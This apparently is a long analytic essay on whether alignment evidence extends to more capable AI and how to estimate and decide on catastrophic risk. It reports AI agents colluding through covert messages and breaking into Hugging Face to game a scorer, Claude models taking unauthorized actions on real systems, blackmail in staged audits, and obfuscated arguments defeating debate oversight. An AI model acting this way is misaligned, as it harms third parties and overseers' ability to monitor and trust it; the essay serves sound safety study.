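Training on about ten thousand examples of the right choice helped only modestly, but examples that included reasons for the choice nearly eliminated the problem. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set while using one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the dilemma in them is someone else's and Claude takes no action. Claude drafted each answer in these conversations and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without the rewriting, the rate after training was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

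The advice-trained model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. Training on close copies of the test lowered the test score but did not improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider that kind of training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the fault.

In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. The best combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The researchers think that when safety training gives a model no guidance, the model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue machines. In support of this, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

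These results bear on the argument that good behaviour in training does not determine a system's goals. Training on two sets of examples that showed Claude making the same choice in the same kind of dilemma produced failure rates of 15% and 3%, so the choice alone did not determine what the model learned. But developers were able to shift the outcome in the direction they wanted, which the argument by itself gives no reason to expect.

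OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same idea of shaping a model with documents before its final training, with less encouraging results. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained for reasoning. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved much like those trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

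Kutasov and colleagues, on the other hand, found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because the models and documents differed. But Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which already pushes a model toward good conduct. Companies also train models heavily to complete tasks, which is a harder test. The researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

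Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier summary of experience at the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalized poorly. They reached a better one by trying many variants against a test they had kept separate from the training data. Training can therefore generalize well, but researchers find methods that do by trial and error, which works only while they have a test they can trust.

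### What agents did on real networks

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skill. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

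Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. For many this was impossible because the flaw could not give them what the task required. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part.

The agents' reasons are the most useful detail for understanding learned goals. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but didn't submit them because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They were trying to pass a check that didn't exist, and had largely given up on the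 task OpenAI wanted them to do.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and some asked whether it was ethical, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their behavior. One agent gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did. In one case, an agent dropped a plan to email the owner of a dataset after another agent objected. But such doubts rarely changed the agents' behavior much. Across roughly 1,300 records, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

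This is close to what Baum and colleagues predict when a system treats a norm as a cost to weigh against finishing the task. It also somewhat supports the theory that almost any goal leads an agent to seek resources, since 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Other findings fit less well with the idea that the agents simply wanted points. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest, and agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

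Nobody outside OpenAI has established where these tendencies came from. How they arose in training was outside the investigation's scope, although one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

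In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In a separate evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

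In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its security practices and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Such failures are more common in some settings than in others. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as severe as its four cases, but many of those records came from settings where a model could not reach a real system. In the British evaluation, the rate was about one run in five. The average rate across all uses can therefore be low even if the rate is high in the few situations that matter. The models in these evaluations ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models were inclined to do than of the danger to ordinary users.

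Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller lapses, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic found that these had minimal real-world impact, but they resemble the serious incidents in that Claude continued a task after reaching a limit that should have stopped it.

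### Whether the evidence extends to more capable systems

Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the alignment problem. When a person can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, developers know what to fix and can check that the fix worked. The misaligned characters that models have adopted were easy to catch because their bad intentions were explicit in their written reasoning, they did little to hide their conduct, and they treated fake scenarios as real.

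Hubinger expects this to change as models improve. A weak model that tries to act like a scheming superintelligence will do it badly, and training will not favour the attempt, but a much stronger model could do it well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubts that this will happen. Models learn their characters from human writing, and no superintelligence has contributed to it, so Garriga-Alonso expects misaligned characters to stay at a human level and behave badly in ways people can verify. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

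Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks, such as running a company for profit over many years. Such training would directly reward gathering money and influence, and a system that had acquired its own long-term goals would have a reason to act aligned until its makers deployed it. In November 2025, Hubinger thought that developers had done little of this training. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, disagreed in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours with people who take comfort from the fact that training tasks last a week or a month at most, which is too short to practise taking over the world. He argued that a plan that takes years can consist of pieces that each take less than a week, and that a model that is good at correcting its errors could carry them out one after another.

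Two developments since Hubinger wrote have weakened the conditions that make the present versions easy. First, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their intentions in plain words, and people could have understood any given passage, but the records were so long that the investigators had to trust another AI to read them.

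Irving, who now works on superintelligence at the research organisation Resolution, expects a sudden change around the point where systems pass human ability, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. All the reassuring evidence comes from before that point. His caution comes partly from working on Sparrow, a chatbot that Google DeepMind was developing in about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it on poetry, it still answered questions without racism but readily wrote racist poems.

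The interviewer suggested that Sparrow was simply a weak model and that a far more capable one would surely see that the rule applies to poems. Irving replied that even a recent Claude model had mistaken a question about a rental contract for a cyberattack. That example seems weaker than the Sparrow one, since it shows excessive caution rather than a value failing to carry over. A capable model almost certainly understands that a rule against racism covers poems, but the agents in the July attack also understood the limits on their task, and most ignored them.

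Irving gives another example from Go, in which a program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Programs can become superhuman at Go by playing against themselves because the rules determine who has won. There is no such rule for judging whether an AI's advice was good for people, so a human judge, or an AI trained to imitate one, has to take the opponent's place. If the judge is weaker than the system, training may teach the system to exploit the judge's mistakes.

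Researchers hope to avoid this with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check work they could not check alone. In one version, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The honest side should have the advantage, researchers hope, because it can point out the other's errors. Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes tested this by having people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest side to win and fixed them one by one, until one appeared that nobody could fix.

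The dishonest debater's strategy was to give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest debater replied that an opponent would be able to point to a real flaw. Such arguments are now called obfuscated arguments.

Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose a false argument has 200 steps and exactly one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check five. If the honest debater can name the bad step, the judge checks it and the liar loses. If nobody knows where it is, the judge can only pick five steps at random, and the chance of finding the error is

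5/200 = 2.5%.

The other 97.5% of the time, the judge sees five correct steps, as would happen with a sound argument. A more capable debater could make the argument longer, and then random checking would help even less.

Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight could run into this problem once people can no longer supervise reliably, though he does not think this is certain. Current experiments with AI debaters cannot settle this, because the models lose accuracy after a few exchanges, which a superintelligence would not do. Combining several safety methods may not help much, because they may well fail at about the same time. According to *Returning to ARC*, even optimists expect monitoring and control to break down when people cannot recognize malicious behaviour that someone points out to them, and nobody knows when that will happen.

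Leike accepts much of this and says no one has solved the problem of aligning systems whose actions people cannot understand. But Leike argues that human researchers do not have to solve it themselves, and need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough to be trusted with the work. They can read and understand what such a system does because alignment research is their own field. If human researchers could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, an equally good AI could too, and much faster.

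Some recent evidence supports the first part of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks measure. Leike admits to little progress on hard tasks without clear measures of success, and much alignment research involves such tasks.

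The reply makes the immediate target easier to reach, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that making the AI researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems, possibly in the middle of a race. A reader responding to Leike adds that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. And if human researchers could never solve the problem in time, an AI that only matches their ability would help only by working faster.

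| Evidence | What it can show about more capable systems | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | Whether each new model behaves better than the last in scenarios that an auditor can stage | How a model acts when it recognizes the test, or when the judge cannot follow what it did |
| Training experiments, such as those of Kutasov and colleagues | That values can carry over to unfamiliar situations, and which methods deserve a trial on larger models | Whether those methods will still work when nobody can check the result |
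| Incidents on real networks | That a model can recognize a limit and cross it anyway to finish a task | Which part of training caused this, unless investigators can study the training too |
| Written reasoning | Why an agent acted, if it needs to write its thoughts down to do the task | Reasoning that the model keeps internal |
| Sparrow and the debate experiments | Specific ways in which training or oversight could fail | How likely those failures are, or at what level of ability they would begin |
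| Automated alignment research by Chen and colleagues | That AI can help repair faults that people know how to measure | That it can find and repair faults for which no measure exists |

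## Estimating the risk when the safety argument itself may be wrong

The results of audits and training experiments are consistent with very different views of how hard it will be to align systems whose work nobody can check. Someone who needs to estimate the risk can begin by assigning a probability to each view.

### From a scale of difficulty to a probability

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how different groups spread their probability over levels of difficulty for alignment. After "trivial" comes the steam engine, which inventors improved by tinkering. Harder still is the Apollo programme, which needed an enormous organised effort to land people on the Moon. Next is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too. Specialists have worked on it for decades without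 solving it. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a long attempt to place alignment on the scale, goes on to "Shades of Impossible".

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, then alignment is either trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine, and they will probably cope. But Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, and sees little evidence against this so far. Hubinger is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, but allows that it could come close.

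The scale roughly matches the easy, middle and hard cases, but it leaves out time. The United States took eight years to reach the Moon after President Kennedy set the goal. An alignment problem that took as long to solve would be the middle case for a developer with ten years to work on it and the hard case for a developer with two.

Risk depends on whether people can recover from failure, as well as on how difficult the problem is. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 that never worked well, and other inventors improved on it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes and, by some accounts, drove it into a wall. People learned to build steam engines through such failures. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were permanent, even a problem no harder than building a steam engine could be fatal, because nobody could fix the design afterwards.

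Converting the scale to a probability of catastrophe requires estimating how likely each level is to be the true one and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Level | Chance that this is the true level | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Steam engine | 35% | 5% | 1.75% |
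| Apollo | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| P versus NP | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Impossible | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |

The contributions add up to about 33%. If encouraging experiments led the estimator to move ten percentage points of belief from the Apollo level to the steam engine level, the total would fall to 29%. If governments instead gave researchers enough time to halve the danger at the Apollo level, it would fall to about 26%.

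The risk depends on what people do as well as on how hard the problem is. Two researchers who agree about the difficulty can still report different risks if one expects governments to step in and the other expects a race. An estimate is hard to use unless the researcher also states what they assumed people would do.

### Adding up several ways to fail

Another approach is to list the ways alignment could fail and estimate each. Hubinger did this in a presentation at the beginning of 2024, for inner alignment only:

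- Scaling up models that only predict text produces misaligned ones: 5 to 10% likely to be a catastrophic problem.
- Reinforcement learning on top of those models accidentally selects misaligned characters: 10 to 15%.
- Enough reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world selects agents that seek power and resources: 20 to 25%.

Hubinger later cut the estimate for text prediction to between 1 and 5%. He and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that training a system purely to predict should yield a predictor with no goals of its own, and this had stayed true as models grew much larger. Evidence can therefore change such estimates, but this revision covered only the kind of training Hubinger had always thought least worrying, and training on long tasks had barely begun when he wrote.

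The combined risk depends on how far the three failures overlap. Take the original midpoints of 7.5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. If the smaller risks arise only in worlds where long-task training fails too, the chance of at least one failure is just the largest figure, 22.5%. If the failures are independent, it is

1 − (0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775) ≈ 37%.

If no two can happen together, the figures add up to 42.5%. Using the later estimate for text prediction, which has a midpoint of 3%, changes the three results to 22.5%, 34% and 38%.

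Some overlap seems likely, because the same weakness, such as an inability to tell whether a model has good motives or is only acting as if it does, could let through both a misaligned character and a power-seeking agent. That overlap is a reason to estimate a lower risk than the figure that assumes independence. A reason to estimate a higher risk is that the list leaves out what Hubinger calls outer alignment, the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. "A catastrophic problem" also doesn't have to mean extinction. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The two sets of figures are compatible because they describe different events.

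### What a low estimate leaves out

Suppose a developer reports that a new system carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The developer may have made a mistake that no one has noticed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

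P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A) is the reported figure. The reader has to supply the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader is 90% confident in the argument and thinks a catastrophe would be 20% likely if it were wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer did more work within the same argument and cut the reported risk tenfold, the total would only fall to 2.0%. If outside reviewers checked the argument and raised the reader's confidence to 99%, the total would fall to 0.3%.

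Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from how it loses heat. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model ignored the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

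An argument that an AI is safe can fail in the same places. Its theory might be that values learned in training carry over to new situations, and its model might be that staged scenarios resemble the situations the system will meet. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail score, for instance, is not reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The argument can also fail through simple mistakes. For example, no analysis of Claude's values would have caught the configuration error that left Claude connected to the internet during Anthropic's hacking evaluations.

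Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often careful arguments turn out to be wrong. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They treat this as a minimum for the share of papers that are seriously flawed, since not every flawed paper is retracted.

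The main case is the safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the accelerator might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying the stars. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

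The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. An unsound safety argument does not mean that the activity is dangerous, so the formula needs a separate figure for the danger if the argument is unsound.

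Some stated risks are so small that the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support a number that small.

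### Objections to the correction

Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that when the stated risk is tiny, almost any alternative will be higher. By the same reasoning, when the stated risk is close to 100%, almost any alternative will be lower, so the correction reduces the estimates of confident pessimists. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, forecast extinction. Suppose a reader thinks extinction would be 95% likely if their argument is sound, gives it a 60% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 10% otherwise. With these invented figures, the total risk is 61%. The argument also needs several premises to be true together, and any of them could be false.

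Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for very capable AI, because people have described a way that building it could kill everyone, though others dispute it. Nobody has described a way that declining to build it would be as likely to do so.

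Some chance of a mistake will always remain. A second argument can reduce it, but only if the two are unlikely to fail together. In the invented example, a second argument that is also 90% reliable and fails independently would leave a 1% chance that both are wrong, and the total risk would drop from 2.1% to 0.3%. But if the second argument fails in 80% of the cases where the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same AI to read the records, there is an 8% chance that both are wrong, and the total risk is still 1.7%. Irving raises this problem in warning that safety methods may all break down at about the same time.

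My own sense of where the formula is weakest would be the figure for P(X | not A).

Nobody has a collection of failed safety arguments for superintelligence that could be used to estimate this probability. The invented example used 20%. If the probability were 2%, the total risk would be 0.3%, and if it were 50%, the total risk would be 5.1%.

One way around this is to work out what someone must believe to accept the risk. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the experiment would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, was below 0.15%. They find no justification for a figure that low.

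We can do the same for the AI example. Someone who will tolerate a total risk of 1% and has 90% confidence in the argument must believe that a catastrophe would be at most about 9% likely if the argument failed. A developer can argue for or against that claim directly, for instance by describing what else would stop the system.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Expert surveys produce widely different estimates, partly because the questions and respondents differ. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a poll by the research group AI Impacts in which half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, at 5% or more. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together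 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Survey | Who took part | Chance of what | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%; the middle half from 14% to 50%; full range 5% to 95% |
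| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Subject experts and superforecasters | AI causes human extinction between 2023 and 2100 | The middle 90% from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero |

None of these groups is clearly the one to trust. Most people who attend a summit on existential security already think the danger is serious. AI researchers are a broader group, but being good at building AI doesn't make them good at forecasting its effects. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. The tournament and the AI Impacts poll also predate the agents that broke into real networks in 2026.

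Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The summit's question did not mention AI, so an answer could include the risk of nuclear war. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. These two could expect much the same future and give different numbers.

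Scientific American objects that the wording of the extinction question steers people's answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that framing affects answers, and says the group therefore asks several versions of some questions and reports the differences. The group also keeps the questions almost identical from one survey to the next. Repeating a biased question can still show whether opinion is changing, even if it gives the wrong level of opinion.

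*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. They don't necessarily think a catastrophe is likely, since a researcher who puts the risk at 3% might well want to slow down.

Individual estimates are just as scattered. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026), a sceptic, writes that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. David Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected, yet Transformer gives the lower end of his range as 5%. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. He would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20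 years, but in April 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Hinton may not have changed his mind, since the lower figure is advice to governments about the next 20 years and the higher one is his personal view with no time limit.

In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He is "not claiming precision" and uses the figure to convey that several basic debates are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course.

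Not knowing what will happen doesn't by itself imply a 50% risk, because the estimate depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone with no idea might give survival and extinction one half each, or give the easy, middle and hard cases a third each. Irving does offer some basis for an estimate, since he says that AI's capacities, AI's motivations and human actions all affect the odds. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three to go badly, and each has an invented 80% chance of doing so once the earlier ones have. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. At 60% each it would be 22%, and at 90% it would be 73%. Moderate disagreements about each factor can therefore produce very different estimates of the overall risk.

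In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving recalls having the same disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up, and Irving doubted it. Irving suspects that people who trust generalization are more likely to stay at the companies. If so, a survey of the companies' staff would underrepresent people who doubt it.

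### Whether to use such numbers at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on these figures. Anyone estimating the chance of extinction, like Knight's manufacturer, has no record of similar cases to work from. Scientists can sometimes do without records if they have a good theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path, but no theory that good connects AI training to extinction. This leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

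A good forecasting record is only weak evidence that someone's estimates of rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters each assess 50 unrelated disasters, and one gives every disaster a 1% chance while the other gives every one 0.01%. Even if the higher figure is right, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 will happen. Nobody could then tell from the forecasters' records which of them to believe about the next disaster.

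Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Her article also shows how easily a writer can lose the conditions attached to such a figure. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, but Shendruk gives the deadline as 2030.

The usual reply is that decision-makers have to work with imprecise estimates, because doing nothing is also one of their options. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. In risk management, probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to derive them from qualitative judgements.

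A regulator who refuses to estimate a system's risk can still imply a limit on it by approving the system. Suppose the regulator considers a catastrophe 1,000 times worse than a year's delay, believes the delay would prevent it, and compares options by multiplying each loss by its probability. Approval then makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is below 0.1%, which is a much stronger claim than "we can't know".

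Describing a risk in words also leaves its probability unclear. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take this to mean 2% and another 30%, without either realizing that they disagree.

The reply applies only to a regulator who multiplies losses by probabilities, because only then does the decision imply a hidden number. Some decision rules don't require that calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that make society more resilient whatever the true risk is, so they aren't recommending inaction. Their argument is strong against a law that takes effect at a risk estimate of 10% but not 9%, though it doesn't justify treating an unreliable estimate as a low one. Refusing to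 give a number is reasonable if the person also says which assumptions the decision rests on and what evidence would change it.

### Giving a range

A decision-maker can give a range of probabilities if a single number seems too precise and giving no estimate seems uninformative. Statisticians call this imprecise probability. Every probability in the range is consistent with the evidence, and the decision-maker does not claim to know which is best.

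The formula for argument failure works with ranges as well as single numbers. In another invented example, the developer's reported risk is still 0.1%, but reviewers can say only that the argument is between 70% and 95% likely to be sound, and that a catastrophe would be between 5% and 50% likely if it were unsound.

Lowest total: 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

Highest total: 0.001 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 15%

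The range is wide, but anyone who accepts these inputs can neither keep quoting 0.1% nor say that disaster is more likely than not. The reviewers could narrow the range by studying how often a failed argument would lead to catastrophe. If they could establish that it would do so at most 10% of the time, the upper end would fall from 15% to about 3%.

New evidence can shift both ends of a range of probabilities. Suppose a system passes a test that a safe system is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, a starting range of 1% to 50% for the probability that the system is dangerous falls to roughly 0.1% to 9%. Someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 100% still has that range after the test, because probabilities close enough to 0 or 100% barely change. A range therefore has to exclude some probabilities at the start if the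 evidence is to change it.

The ends of a range are also judgements, and critics can fairly ask why the lower one is 1% and not 0.1%. It helps to break the estimate into steps that people can argue about separately. Alexander does some of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines a "superintelligence gap" as the time between human-level AI and an AI that could, given laboratories and factories, advance technology by a century in one year. People can disagree about the gap's length without first settling whether humanity will survive.

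Sometimes a wide disagreement makes little practical difference. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two forecasters disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo above 50%, but they agreed that either figure is high enough for society to need a workable plan.

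## Choosing a decision rule

People who agree on the risk can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two regulators both think there is a 10% chance that no method will align a new generation of AI in time. One approves the AI with conditions because he thinks the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm, and the other refuses because she considers the worst outcome intolerable. They follow different decision rules, so better estimates alone may never bring them to agree.

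An example makes the differences easier to see. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Option | Easy case | Middle case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Go ahead in stages | 80 | 70 | −60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero stands for life without more capable AI, and −1,000 for an irreversible catastrophe. In the easy case, proceeding in stages scores slightly lower than simply proceeding because the checks take time. In the middle case, developers find the problem early, stop to fix it and then continue. In the hard case, they find they can't fix it and give up, having lost 60 through wasted effort and smaller accidents.

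### Weighing outcomes by their probability

To find an option's expected value, the decision-maker multiplies each score by the probability of that case and adds the results. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. If the easy, middle and hard cases have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected value of going ahead in stages is

0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × (−60) = 63.

Other probabilities lead to other choices.

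| Probabilities (easy, middle, hard) | Proceed | Stages | Halt | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −340 | 63 | 0 | Stages |
| 0.99, 0.008, 0.002 | 89 | 79.6 | 0 | Proceed |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −890 | −20 | 0 | Halt |

With these scores, proceeding is best only if the middle and hard cases together are less than about 2% likely. Halting is best only if the hard case alone is more than about 54% likely.

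Many economists would maximize expected value even for questions as uncertain as those about AI. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy is to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad 2022, *Tough enough?*). Nick Bostrom also uses expected value in a model of when to launch superintelligence.

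The usual worry about this advice is that an option chosen using someone's best guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. Someone who gives the easy case a 99% probability will proceed, because they expect that to score about 9 points more than going in stages. If the right probability were 90%, with the rest divided in the same proportion, proceeding would be about 86 points worse in expectation than going in stages.

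A range can be enough to decide, though. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting because its benefits exceed its cost anywhere in that range. Similarly, in the AI table, going ahead in stages has the highest expected value whenever the hard case is between 5% and 40% likely, so anyone confident that the probability is in that range should go ahead in stages.

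Treating the three cases as equally likely would also favour stages, with an expected value of 30, but Sunstein calls that assumption arbitrary.

### Rules that do without probabilities

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst scores in the table are −1,000 for proceeding, −60 for stages and 0 for halting, so someone following maximin would halt. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another.

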